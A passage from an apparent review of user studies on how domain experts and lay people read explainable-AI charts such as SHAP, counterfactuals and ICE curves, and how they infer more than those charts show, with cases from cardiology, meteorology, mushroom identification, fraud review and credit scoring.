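The counterfactual table caused a different mistake. Each of its three rows was a separate what-if scenario for the patient, but six of the fifteen first read the rows as a series of measurements over time. This is an easy mistake for doctors to make because they often see successive blood results. Someone who makes it can read every number correctly and still believe that the patient's condition is changing.

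Almost all participants could easily read the Anchors rule, which gave thresholds for two blood values and a risk band of 67% to 100%. "It's simple, just three lines and it's immediately clear," said one cardiologist. But ten participants criticised the rule as too simple, and ten ranked it last. The internist already knew the information in it and saw no need to get it from a computer.

### Naming the most influential features

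Experts seem to find it easier to say which features matter most. The evidence includes the evaluation of XALIGN, a display by Kathirgamanathan and colleagues that shows several explanations side by side.

The researchers tested XALIGN on a problem from meteorology. The ICON weather model calculates how much ice clouds contain, and instruments on the ground measure the same quantity. From five months of 2020 data, the researchers marked out 2,148 events in which ice appeared in both the weather model and the observations, only in the weather model, or only in the observations. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to tell the three kinds of event apart using 32 measurements such as temperature, pressure and cloud cover. XALIGN explains this random forest rather than the weather model.

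The display is a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each range of its values. Red cells mark values that push the forest towards predicting the chosen kind of event, and blue cells mark values that push it away. The square on each cell is larger when more of the forest's if-then rules involve that range. Three of these grids appear side by side, two based on versions of SHAP and one on LIME.

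Three specialists evaluated it in individual think-aloud interviews. Only one was a meteorologist, who regularly worked with ICON data. The other two were visualisation experts who already knew feature attribution, and one of them also knew rule-based models in depth.

Before the tasks, the researchers gave every participant a walkthrough of the tool and taught them to read the display, using data on German loan applicants. They then introduced the weather data and the prediction task, and started only when the participant was satisfied that they understood both. The session itself had four phases:

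1. The participant looked at the view for events that appeared only in the weather model and answered set questions, which checked whether they could read it.
2. Open questions followed, to see whether they could draw insights from the tool.
3. They rated statements about the tool on a five-point scale.
4. A closing discussion collected criticism and ideas for further uses.

All three agreed that they could identify which features drove the prediction, and they said they could see at a glance which carried the most weight. They also agreed that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much, and strongly agreed that they would use it on other data. These are opinions from the third phase and comments from the interviews. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues do not report how many answers were right in the first phase.

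The evidence for domain experts is one successful session after careful teaching. By the formula for clean runs, a single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% among meteorologists. The result is more believable because the task is easy. A reader who knows that deeper colours mean stronger effects only has to find the rows with the deepest colours.

The cardiologists in the study by Haas and colleagues could also name the leading feature, NT-proBNP, a blood marker used in diagnosing heart failure. One of them said they would have guessed this anyway. An expert can therefore answer correctly from medical knowledge without learning anything from the chart. A proper test would need some charts in which an unexpected feature comes first, so that guessing gives the wrong answer.

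### Relating two displays

Experts often say they want more than one explanation. Eight of the fifteen heart-care professionals wanted a combination, and one suggested showing a SHAP chart by default and the counterfactual table on click. However, none of them had to interpret two explanations that seemed to conflict. The doctors in Pavia had three explanations for every patient, and the two who thought aloud often skipped the hardest one.

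Users of XALIGN have to relate two displays, because the coloured cells and the squares on top of them measure different things. In the weather data, the minimum height of an event had large squares for all three kinds of event but mostly pale cells. It looks as though minimum height is important in the rules but unimportant in the attributions.

A large square can appear on a pale cell because the square's size reflects the number of rules, while the cell's shade reflects the change in the average prediction. The decision trees often split the events by minimum height, and every path through such a split adds to the rule count, whether the split is near the top of a tree or the bottom. Many of these splits are deep in a tree, where they apply to few events and barely change the average prediction. To understand this, a reader has to know how a random forest produces its rules, which studying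 clouds doesn't teach.

The meteorologist's hardest step was connecting the rules with the attributions. The link was less intuitive to the meteorologist than to the two visualisation experts, although all three had the same walkthrough. An introduction evidently doesn't always prevent this difficulty.

The choice of practice material may have contributed. Participants learned on the loan data, whose charts Kathirgamanathan and colleagues describe as easier to interpret than the weather charts. The loan data had only two outcomes, good and bad credit risks, so anything that raises the chance of one lowers the chance of the other. The weather data had three, each with its own view, and red meant something different in each. Participants asked to see the three kinds of event side by side. The researchers added a tab for this after the study but haven't yet tested it.

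### Saying why the model made a prediction

The three participants who used XALIGN were less confident about why the model made a prediction. One agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and two were unsure. All three said that the tool showed which features were important but made it harder to work out why the model made a particular prediction. Two thought they would get more out of the tool with more time.

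Kathirgamanathan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to interactions between features, like the one between creatinine and age in the worked SHAP example. XALIGN doesn't mark these interactions either. Each cell also shows an average over many events, so the display can't fully explain any single event. The two participants who were unsure were probably right to be, and the one who agreed may have been overconfident, though a rating alone can't confirm that.

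The richest evidence on this task comes from a mushroom experiment reported in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (Bobek, Rak and colleagues, 2024). Three groups of people in Poland, where picking wild mushrooms is a tradition, saw the same explanations. A companion paper, *XAI-FUNGI* (Bobek, Korycińska and colleagues, 2024), describes the procedure and makes the 39 interview transcripts public.

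The model predicted whether a mushroom was edible from features such as stalk colour and cap width, and was right for 99.97% of specimens. Participants went through 14 slides, which included plain statistics, two kinds of SHAP chart, a LIME chart, Anchors rules and a counterfactual table. The slides had written legends. The legend for the waterfall chart (the SHAP chart for a single mushroom), for example, explained the starting value, the coloured bands and the final prediction.

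Each participant thought aloud while answering 17 questions about the slides. If someone fell silent, the interviewer gave a neutral reminder, such as asking what they were looking at. The researchers had warned everyone that the model didn't cover every factor that affects edibility. This setup was close to unaided use, much closer than the interviews with heart-care professionals.

Thirteen participants were mushroom experts. They included growers, a doctoral student in mycology, nature educators and moderators of large online groups that identify mushrooms. Most of the experts held an official identification certificate. Eight participants were students of computer science and related subjects, and eighteen studied humanities or social sciences such as psychology and journalism.

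| | Mushroom experts | Data-science students | Humanities and social-science students |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they talked about most, compared with the others | Species, and whether the data matched real mushrooms | Whether the charts were comprehensible and representative | Colours, layout and extra material they would like |
| Typical feelings | Overwhelmed | Interested, but also overwhelmed and confused | Uncertain, tired, reluctant, nervous |
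| How they rated the explanations | Rather understandable, moderately difficult | Rather understandable, moderately or rather difficult | Rather incomprehensible, rather difficult |

The experts used the charts to judge the data. When the interviewer asked what they learned from a chart about telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, all thirteen replied that it depends on the species. About three quarters speculated about how the model had assigned specimens to species, or what extra information would improve it. As soon as a chart conflicted with what they knew, they stopped interpreting it.

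Sometimes the experts talked about the biology of fungi instead of interpreting a slide. Bobek and colleagues call this "omission" and found it only among the experts. Some couldn't read the chart and fell back on a subject they knew well. Others refused to interpret it because they thought the data were worthless for identifying a species. A questionnaire would record both as missing answers, even though those who couldn't read the chart need a clearer one and those who refused need a better dataset.

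The experts had reason to complain about the dataset. Part of it was artificial, generated from a smaller number of real observations, and mushrooms of unknown edibility were counted as inedible or poisonous. But the predictions of a model trained on poor data can still be explained, and explaining them may be the best way to show what is wrong with the model. The experts related the charts directly to real mushrooms and, according to Bobek and colleagues, didn't try to work out how the model had arrived at its results.

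The students had the opposite problem. They tried to decipher the charts but mostly couldn't connect them with real mushrooms, so they never got a full picture of how the model worked either. A few asked whether the data were credible and whether it would be safe to use these clues in a forest. Some trusted the AI so much that they were ready to set aside their own knowledge, which they described as extensive. Others assumed that competent experts had helped compile the data, or suspected that ChatGPT had made them up. To the researchers' surprise, skill in reading charts made no real difference to how well the students interpreted the explanations.

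Anchors, which explain a prediction with a short rule, did well with both groups of students. In one task the students could rearrange the slides and discard any that didn't help, and nobody discarded the rules. Most left them at the end as a summary, but four humanities students moved them forward so the audience would see something readable sooner. The heart-care professionals had ranked the same type of explanation last. A short rule may be more useful to people who don't already know what it says.

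In this study, people's ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to what they did. The experts called the explanations "rather understandable", as the data-science students did, but they felt overwhelmed far more often and sometimes gave up on the charts. Most people in all three groups considered these the most difficult visualisations they had ever seen.

The setting may also explain some of the differences between the groups. The experts took part by video call, while the students sat in a room at their university with a member of its teaching staff, which could have made them more deferential. The main analysis counts themes in what people said, so it describes how each group approached the charts, not how often they were right. Only the students had to classify three mushrooms as edible or not, so the study can't show whether the explanations would lead an expert to a better or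 worse decision about what to eat.

### Choosing an action

The heart-care professionals discussed decisions only hypothetically, when Haas and colleagues asked them to imagine using the tool in their daily work. Twelve of the fifteen said something positive about acting on the SHAP chart, ten about the Anchors rule and nine about the counterfactual table. One cardiologist said they would have used the SHAP chart to help set medication doses and would have looked into possible anaemia or iron deficiency.

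The doctors disagreed most about the counterfactual table. In one of its scenarios, a higher level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, went with a lower risk. One cardiologist thought the table showed which treatments to pursue. Another warned that it might prompt someone to give a blood transfusion, "which wouldn't be the right step". The internist pointed out that doctors can't directly influence NT-proBNP, so a scenario with a lower value doesn't help them. All of them had read the table correctly but disagreed about what a doctor may conclude from it, and more practice with reading axes would not resolve that disagreement.

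Several participants also wanted information that the explanations left out, such as normal ranges and trends. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little by itself, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately.

Researchers have to score decisions to find out whether explanations improve them. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) scored 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Some cases were real financial transactions in a test copy of a working fraud-review system. Others came from four public datasets on subjects such as consumer credit and the health of pregnant women. The participants saw the model's score, a bar chart of Shapley values (the quantities that SHAP estimates) and short written reasons derived from the bars. They decided whether each case was a risk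 and reported their confidence and whether the explanation was clear.

The researchers compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they assume about a "missing" feature. In the creatinine example, one version would replace a missing creatinine value with the average, and another would draw values from patients who resemble this one. Each participant also reviewed some cases without an explanation, for comparison.

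None of the eight explanation versions reliably improved accuracy. The estimated odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. At those estimates, someone who would otherwise get 80% of cases right would get between 75% and 83% right, and chance could account for all of the differences. The explanations didn't speed up decisions on the slowest cases either. But with three of the versions, participants had about 1.5 times the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence.

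The version participants found clearest was not one of those three, and it didn't reliably improve their accuracy either. A manager who chose a chart by asking analysts which was clearest or made them most confident would have learned nothing about how good their decisions were.

This is stronger evidence than any of the interviews, but it is only partly about domain experts. The analysis pools all five datasets, so it includes cases where an expert is a lay user, such as a fraud analyst assessing a pregnancy. Professional analysts were about 12% faster than the other participants on a typical case but no more accurate. The study used only tabular data. It also didn't follow anyone over months of use, so it can't rule out that analysts would eventually learn to get more from the charts.

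Of the 34 medical imaging studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues that directly measured the effect of explanations on decisions, 23 reported an improvement. But some studies compare doctors who have a prediction and an explanation with doctors who have neither, so the prediction alone may account for the gain. One experiment in the review measured the two separately. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans and got 82.5% right without AI, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was small enough to be chance, and when the heatmaps changed a surgeon's mind, the change was a mistake 31% of the time.

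Only four of the 51 studies involved real or nearly real patients during normal work. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays during their shifts, but they didn't change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. Another reported significantly better diagnoses at three medical centres. The two studies differed in specialty, setting and the design of the explanation, so it isn't clear which of these led to the different results.

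## Reading more into an explanation than it says

A doctor can read every number on a chart correctly and still draw a conclusion that the chart doesn't support. For example, a cardiologist told Haas and colleagues that the counterfactual table showed which treatments to pursue.

Whether a chart supports a conclusion depends on the chart's explanatory scope, the set of questions it can validly answer. To check whether a question is in scope, a reader can imagine two different models that would produce the same chart. If the answer could differ between them, the chart can't settle the question.

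Three things can go wrong when a doctor looks at the SHAP chart from the worked example, with its bar of 15 points for creatinine:

- The doctor misreads the bar, for instance by taking 15 for the blood value itself.
- The doctor reads the bar correctly but infers something it doesn't show, such as that an even higher creatinine value would raise the predicted risk further.
- The doctor doesn't notice having gone beyond the chart, and remembers the inference as something the chart showed.

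A label on the axis may prevent the misreading. Inferring more than the chart shows does little harm if the doctor knows the inference is a guess that needs checking, but a doctor who believes the chart showed it has no reason to check.

### What the 15 points leave open

Suppose the patient's creatinine is 2.0 mg/dL. In the worked example, the expected prediction from the patient's age alone was 25%. To get that figure, software can keep the age fixed, substitute the creatinine values of other patients, and average the predictions. Here are two made-up models, with their predictions for patients of this age:

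| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Share of patients | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70% | 17% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 2.0 (this patient) | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 2.5 | 5% | 52% | 38% |
| 3.0 | 5% | 60% | 32% |
| Weighted average | | 25% | 25% |

Both models predict 45% for this patient and average 25% over all creatinine values at this patient's age. The SHAP calculation also uses the 20% base value and the 30% for creatinine alone. Those two figures also depend on patients of other ages, so they can be the same in both models, in which case creatinine gets 15 points in each. But if this patient's creatinine rose from 2.0 to 2.5, the predicted risk would rise to 52% in model A and fall to 38% in model B.

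Model B looks medically odd, but a model could learn such a pattern from records in which the patients with the highest values got closer care and so deteriorated less often. An ICE curve would reveal the fall, but it wouldn't show what happens to a patient whose creatinine actually changes, because it shows only how the model's prediction changes.

Researchers also read too much into explanations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes published papers that claim raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by an amount equal to the feature's score. No standard attribution method supports that claim without strong extra assumptions, and a claim about causes in the world needs a separate causal model.

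Careless wording makes the error more likely. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internal-medicine physicians reviewed explanations that included statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". They rated the counterfactual statements 4.2 out of 5 on average, and one physician praised them as guidance for counselling patients. But a counterfactual shows only that the model's predicted risk would fall. The physicians weren't asked to say what followed from the statements, so the study can't show how many took the cholesterol claim for a medical fact.

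Even when a counterfactual shows people what to change, they may infer too much from it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a 32-year-old whose bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. This doesn't guarantee that $15,000 would also be enough, or that the advice will still hold when she has finished saving at 34, though she would naturally assume both. A complicated model may approve an applicant with $14,000 and reject one with more, and she couldn't tell from the bank's letter whether hers does.

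### Four questions about one credit applicant

In a study published in September 2026, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine adults to learn how people make such inferences. The participants had all applied for a credit card before, and none had formal training in machine learning. Each interview lasted 70 to 90 minutes.

The participants looked at an application for a higher credit limit from a fictional customer called Alex. A neural network had given Alex a score of 31 based on six features. They saw three explanations of this score, one at a time: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves. They had two minutes to study each one, then answered four questions using only that explanation and said how they had reached each answer.

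No explanation could answer all four questions. The table gives the number of participants, out of nine, who made an unsupported inference:

| Question | SHAP chart | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on the score? | in scope | 7 | 9 |
| Did the current value of this feature raise or lower the score? | in scope | 4 | 6 |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 | 1 | in scope |
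| What could Alex change to reach a score of 50? | 3 | in scope | in scope |

The participants generally did well on questions within the explanation's scope. They tended to answer the others using a rule they had made up for reading the chart. All nine ranked the features by the size or shape of their ICE curves. One picked the on-time payment rate as the most important feature because its curve was the steepest. But a steep curve means that a small change in the payment rate would change the score a lot. It doesn't show how much the applicant's current rate contributed to the score, which depends on how that rate compares with other applicants' rates. An ordinary rate can contribute nothing even where the curve is steep.

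Four participants made the creatinine mistake with the SHAP chart. One saw three features with negative contributions and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". With the counterfactual, seven assumed that the features Alex would have to change had mattered most.

One inference that Xuan and colleagues accept as valid is also doubtful. All nine participants added up the effects from several ICE curves to work out how Alex could reach 50. Each curve holds the other features fixed, so adding the effects is safe only if the features don't interact, but creatinine and age did interact in the worked SHAP example.

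The wording of the questions may have encouraged some of the errors, since "Which three features had the biggest impact?" implies that there is an answer. Unsupported inferences were also far from universal, with 34 in the table out of a possible 63, although Xuan and colleagues write that participants rarely concluded the information was missing. But the problem persisted in a later online experiment where every question came with a "cannot tell from this explanation" option. People who had only the chart and a short note chose that option for just 29% of the unanswerable questions about SHAP charts and 16% of those about ICE curves.

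### Leaky explanations

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", after a term from software development. Programmers use abstractions to hide complicated details behind something simple. An abstraction leaks when someone has to know those details to use it correctly.

An ICE curve doesn't show that the software made it by varying one feature and fixing the rest. People can use the curve to see what a higher value would do without knowing this. But people who want to know which feature was most important need to know how the curve was made to realize that it can't answer their question. Without that knowledge, they fill the gap with their own assumption.

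The idea attributes the errors partly to the chart, not just to careless readers. But it doesn't predict which errors people will make, because every summary leaves something out. Seven people drew wrong conclusions about importance from the counterfactual, while only one did about the effect of a higher value.

More charts should help if users misread explanations only because information is missing. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) proposed pairing explanations so that each corrects the likely misreading of the other, in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*. In their heart-attack example, a feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributes most to the predicted risk, so a patient may think that lowering cholesterol is enough. A counterfactual then shows that small changes in blood pressure and exercise together would change the prediction.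 They hadn't yet tested the proposal on users.

The second stage of the interviews is a partial test, because participants then saw all three explanations of Alex's score on one dashboard, including a feature attribution and a counterfactual. The dashboard had everything they needed, but they didn't reliably correct their answers. Many settled on the explanation they found most intuitive and used it for everything. One person had ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to agree, and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the increases and decreases on the SHAP chart and ignored it.

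In the third stage, participants asked a chatbot their own questions. A language model identified the kind of information they wanted, and ordinary code computed the explanation that could supply it. This made the right information easier to find, but the chatbot never told participants why they couldn't answer the question from their first explanation. One participant read about feature importance and still believed that the features in a counterfactual are the important ones. Another continued to prefer getting the ranking from the ICE curves, because the curves also showed what would happen if a value changed.

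Someone who has misunderstood a chart thus needs both the right answer and a reason to give up the wrong one, and the dashboard and the chatbot supplied only the answer. The interviews show that access to the right chart isn't always enough, but they can't measure how much either tool helped, because all nine participants went through the stages in the same order and there was no comparison group.

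### Feeling sure

People often think they understand something much more deeply than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. For instance, a person may feel certain about how a zip fastener works until somebody asks for the details. The interviews suggest that having to give details doesn't reliably correct the illusion, since participants explained the reasoning behind every answer and many still didn't notice the gap in their understanding.

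In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) measured how confident people are when they draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. They recruited 200 people online in the UK, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each person saw four explanations of a model that estimated the risk of a chronic disease. For each explanation, they judged one statement that it could settle and one that it couldn't. They answered "true", "false" or "cannot infer" and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100.

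The clearest explanation was a map of how the prediction changed with two features. With this map, 85% of people judged the answerable statement correctly, compared with 68% for a bar chart of overall feature importance and 53% for counterfactuals. People did best on the unanswerable statements with counterfactuals, but even then only 39% recognised that they couldn't infer the answer, when guessing at random among three options would give 33%. They did significantly worse with the map and the bar chart. People may therefore be more likely to read too much into an explanation that is easy to read.

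People who did well on the answerable statements were no better at spotting the unanswerable ones. With the bar chart, and with a diagram or formula of the whole model, people who wrongly gave a definite answer were more confident than those who recognised that there was none. With the other two types of explanation, the difference could be due to chance. A designer who asks users how sure they are, or tests only whether they can read the chart, could easily miss the problem.

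### Whether technical training prevents it

An early study suggested that data scientists are also prone to these errors, and that the errors don't come only from not knowing how the software works. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched eleven machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company examine a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP, and others used a generalized additive model, whose prediction is a sum of separate curves for individual features. All had a printed tutorial.

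The researchers planted faults in the data. For a tenth of the high earners, they replaced the recorded age with 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the eleven practitioners noticed anything suspicious. One participant saw the jump and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart showed what the model had learned from bad data, and the participant mistook that for a fact about income. On average, the practitioners noticed 2.5 of six issues, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

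A follow-up survey of 197 data scientists found that most had trouble even reading the charts. For each of three kinds of chart, at most 5.6% could accurately describe the axis with the scores, and about half didn't understand it at all. Many also expected too much of the tools, such as an automatic check for social bias. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts somewhat more accurately and were less willing to put the model into use.

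Some of those charts and tools have since changed, but a later experiment found a similar problem. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a dataset and a model. Those who had ready-made explanation charts spent a fifth as long on the task as those without them and answered 17% less accurately. Neither interactive tools nor previous experience with machine learning or explanation tools solved the problem.

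Kaur and colleagues blame a habit of settling for an answer that seems good enough. Their example is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. If people were asked what change would make the model predict that a 37-year-old survivor would die, they might choose an age of 70, because older passengers were less likely to survive. But the model would still predict survival, because this passenger travelled first class. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the charts, since people without them had to find or write some code themselves and may have learned more about the data that way.

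Training in the specific display may work better than general experience. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) gave ten practitioners a 40-minute tutorial on charts that score how strongly each feature favours one prediction over another. The tutorial included questions to check their understanding. Most then correctly answered questions about a model of news articles, but two gave wrong answers because they confused a negative score with a negative value of the feature. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so we can't tell how much the tutorial contributed, and itasked only questions that the tool could answer.

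In the 2023 survey by Xuan and colleagues, a background in science or engineering helped people understand what an explanation showed but didn't reliably help them recognise what it left out. Technical training therefore seems better at preventing people from misreading an explanation than from reading too much into it, though the survey's technical group was small and probably included few machine-learning specialists.

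### Whether knowing the field prevents it

Unlike lay users, domain experts can tell when a conclusion is absurd. When the counterfactual table paired more haemoglobin with less risk, a cardiologist warned against a needless transfusion. An energy engineer would probably also object to a chart that seemed to imply a turbine should run beyond its limits. Experts are also used to distinguishing markers from causes, and many know that changing a blood value doesn't necessarily cure the disease behind it.

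Some experts are suspicious of the charts themselves, but a general suspicion doesn't help them decide which conclusions to reject. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts want from explanations under European data-protection law, two participants thought SHAP explanations might be misleading, while another said the explanations made the model understandable.

The same knowledge can also make over-reading harder to notice. The participants in the credit study had to invent rules to fill the gaps, but a cardiologist already has a convincing medical explanation. High creatinine is a sign of failing kidneys, so a long red bar seems to confirm that more creatinine means more risk. That may well hold for patients but not for model B. The doctor would then wrongly believe that the model matched medical opinion, and would miss the pattern that a specialist is best placed to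 question. One cardiologist in the study by Haas and colleagues had expected NT-proBNP to come first on the SHAP chart, but agreement about the most important feature doesn't show whether the model's predictions change sensibly when that feature changes.

Expertise probably does more to stop people from acting on an absurd conclusion than from drawing a plausible one. This is a guess from the two lines of argument, because there seems to be no direct test. Studies of clinicians mostly measure whether they find an explanation clear or useful. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians at one institution rated SHAP explanations of a model that predicted whether a patient's diabetes would go away after weight-loss surgery. The clinicians generally found the explanations understandable and potentially helpful for planning care,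 and they rated a statement about eating frequency and snacking highly. But planning care means choosing what to change, and a SHAP chart can't settle that. The study warns against treating the ratings as evidence of clinical benefit.

Xuan and colleagues also leave expert users to future work. A direct test would be fairly easy to set up. Researchers could show cardiologists a SHAP chart for a model like B and ask whether a higher creatinine value would raise the *predicted* risk, with "cannot tell from this chart" as one of the answers. They would also have to ask what the doctors would expect in a real patient, because a doctor who answered "higher" might be either over-reading the chart or giving a sound medical opinion.

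## Knowledge of the model and knowledge of the domain

Medical training helps a cardiologist judge whether higher creatinine means higher risk for a patient, but it doesn't cover what a model's developers built or what a SHAP chart shows.

Model-centric knowledge covers how the model and the explanation method work. It includes how the developers turned raw measurements into features, such as how they filled in missing blood results, as well as what the model does with those features and what the explanation software computes. Domain-centric knowledge covers the field, its data and its decisions. It includes how people take the measurements, such as how a nurse draws a blood sample, as well as what causes what and what anyone can do about a prediction.

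Neither kind belongs to one profession. A cardiologist who learns that SHAP bars start from the average prediction has gained some model-centric knowledge.

### One feature of a fishing-boat model

In *Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko (2026) trained a random forest to recognise from a stretch of a fishing boat's track whether the boat was moving forward, trawling (dragging a net), entering or leaving port, or anchoring. The forest was right 97% of the time. One of its nine features is called "Log10Curvature".

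The feature measures how much the boat's distance from its starting point goes up and down, although its name suggests that it measures how much the course bends. The software adds up the size of every change in that distance, divides the total by the gap between the largest and smallest distance, and takes the base-10 logarithm. If the distance goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 km, the changes add up to 4 and the gap is 4, so the ratio is 1 and the feature is 0. If the boat shuttles back and forth (0, 2, 0, 2, 0 km), the ratio is 8 divided by 2, and the feature is about 0.6. A boat that sails half a circle scores 0 even though its course bends all the way, because it gets steadily further from where it started.

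In a grid like XALIGN's, the researchers compared the forest's rules with three attribution methods. The rules, LIME and one version of SHAP indicated that a low value of this feature favours "forward movement". TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP made for tree-based models, indicated the opposite. To interpret this, a person needs both kinds of knowledge:

| Question | Model-centric knowledge | Domain-centric knowledge |
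|---|---|---|
| What does the name refer to? | Changes in distance from the start, on a logarithmic scale | What courses fishing boats steer |
| How did anyone measure it? | How the developers cut tracks into stretches | Where gaps in position reports could make a winding course look straight |
| What does the score mean? | A negative score is a push away from "forward movement" | Whether such a push makes sense for a real boat |
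| What else could cause the pattern? | An interaction with speed, or a quirk of the explanation method | Trawlers often tow their nets slowly in a straight line |
| What follows for a decision? | How often the forest confuses trawling with forward movement | Whether trawling is legal there, and whether to send a patrol |

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues used domain knowledge to side with the majority, since a boat moving forward should go fairly straight. But they suggest that TreeSHAP, which calculates its scores from the trees themselves, may have picked up an interaction between features. For example, a straight course might count towards trawling when the boat is slow. If the forest has learned that, the odd result describes the forest correctly. A fisheries expert could think of this possibility, but only someone who can run tests on the forest could check it. The researchers worked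 through the example themselves and didn't try the display on fisheries experts.

### The argument for a bridge

The argument for giving experts help has three premises:

1. To interpret an explanation correctly, a person needs both model-centric and domain-centric knowledge.
2. Few people have both.
3. The display doesn't supply the part that its reader lacks.

To interpret explanations correctly, then, experts need another source for the knowledge they lack. This could be a person, a course or a piece of software, and the argument does not show which it should be.

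People use many things safely without knowing how they work, which is a good reason to think that a doctor can use a well-tested *prediction* without model-centric knowledge. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors have relied on for decades because trials showed that it works, although nobody fully understands its mechanism. Interpreting an explanation is a different task, and the example does not show that a doctor can do it without both kinds of knowledge.

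Suppressor variables, which Afroogh and colleagues discuss, show the difference between the two kinds of knowledge. A suppressor variable helps the model correct another feature but doesn't itself predict the outcome. Suppose a laboratory instrument reads too high in warm rooms. Room temperature has nothing to do with the disease, but a model can use it to correct the reading, so temperature may get a large score. A doctor unfamiliar with suppressor variables might reject the model as absurd, while a data scientist (someone who builds and tests models) might mistake warm rooms for a risk factor if they knew nothing about the instrument.

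Experts may not need to know much. To avoid the creatinine mistake, a doctor has to know that the length of a SHAP bar isn't a slope, but doesn't need to know the formula used to calculate it.

Few people now have both kinds of knowledge, and hospitals have found it harder than it sounds to teach experts the part they lack. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of what hospital staff think of tools with explanations. In one, the time needed to explain the tool was a barrier to using it. In another, how well dietitians understood a malnutrition score depended on whether data scientists or their own managers had trained them. Even where training works, it does so by bridging the two kinds of knowledge, so its success doesn't show that a bridge is unnecessary.

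The premise about displays is the weakest of the three. Domain experts mostly lack model-centric knowledge, and much of that is the same for every patient, so a designer could print it on the screen. But fixed text can't answer every question about a particular prediction, such as whether the model's estimate would fall if this patient's creatinine rose. Someone has to think to ask that, and software then has to compute a new explanation. The people who misread Alex's credit score still made some of the same mistakes when a dashboard showed them the right charts. So the premise holds for most displays that researchers have tested, but a better display might make it false.

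The conclusion also applies only if experts interpret explanations at all. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have qualified experts test and certify a system's outputs, so that users could rely on the test results. This would avoid the need to bridge knowledge of the model and knowledge of the domain, but a doctor would have little basis for judging a certified system's surprising prediction about one patient.

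### What data scientists present and what experts ask

The best-known evidence of a gap between data scientists and domain experts dates from 2022. For *Are Metrics Enough?*, Suh, Appleby and colleagues interviewed seven data scientists and six domain experts at a large pharmaceutical company for about an hour each. The domain experts worked in areas such as drug safety, quality assurance and finance. They had experience with regression models, which predict a number, but didn't build them. Everyone answered the same questions, including what they would need to know before recommending a new model.

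The median data scientist mentioned performance metrics, such as the average size of a model's errors, 11 times, compared with 3.5 times for the median expert. All six experts wanted to know when the model might fail to meet their needs. One imagined using a model to tell people that their water was safe to drink, and wanted to know the model's limits before anyone drank it. Experts also asked for examples from their own work and for comparisons with the method they already used.

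The two groups sometimes used the same word differently. "Value" usually meant a number to the data scientists and usefulness to the experts. Such confusion can last, because people don't like to admit it. One expert thought many users would be "too embarrassed to say, I don't get what you're talking about". One data scientist kept definitions in an appendix and turned to them only if someone asked.

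The data scientists lacked knowledge too, and often needed the experts to tell them why the model did badly on certain cases. One expert described unusual data points that looked genuine until someone investigated and found errors in the records. Some experts sent the data scientists documents explaining their terms, their goals and the oddities they already knew about.

About six months later, four of the experts attended two presentations, each proposing to replace an old model with a new one. The first was about the fuel economy of cars and gave a table of metrics. The second was about house prices and added definitions, a description of the data, annotated charts and examples where the new model did worse than the old one. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experts rated those examples 6.75 for helpfulness and the definitions 6.25. They gave a heatmap of errors in different parts of the data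 a 7, but a bar chart of individual errors only 2.75, because it looked much the same for both models.

These ratings show that the experts liked the missing knowledge, but not that they used it well. Everyone saw the plain presentation first, the subjects differed, and nobody scored the experts' understanding. The presentations also concerned how accurate a model is, not what its predictions depend on. The interviews are more useful because experts reported confusion even though all six had used models before and five rated themselves at least "familiar" with data science. A hospital probably can't solve the problem just by choosing staff who have worked with models.

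In the more recent *How to explain it to data scientists?*, Degen, Min and Nagaraja (2025) studied the gap from the data scientists' side. They interviewed twelve data scientists at the engineering company Siemens, who had 3 to 36 years of experience, about an imagined system that would build and maintain models with little human help. The researchers drew diagrams of the information the system might show, asked what was missing, and revised the diagrams.

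The revised diagrams contained information from three domains. In a factory where a model inspects circuit boards, these would be:

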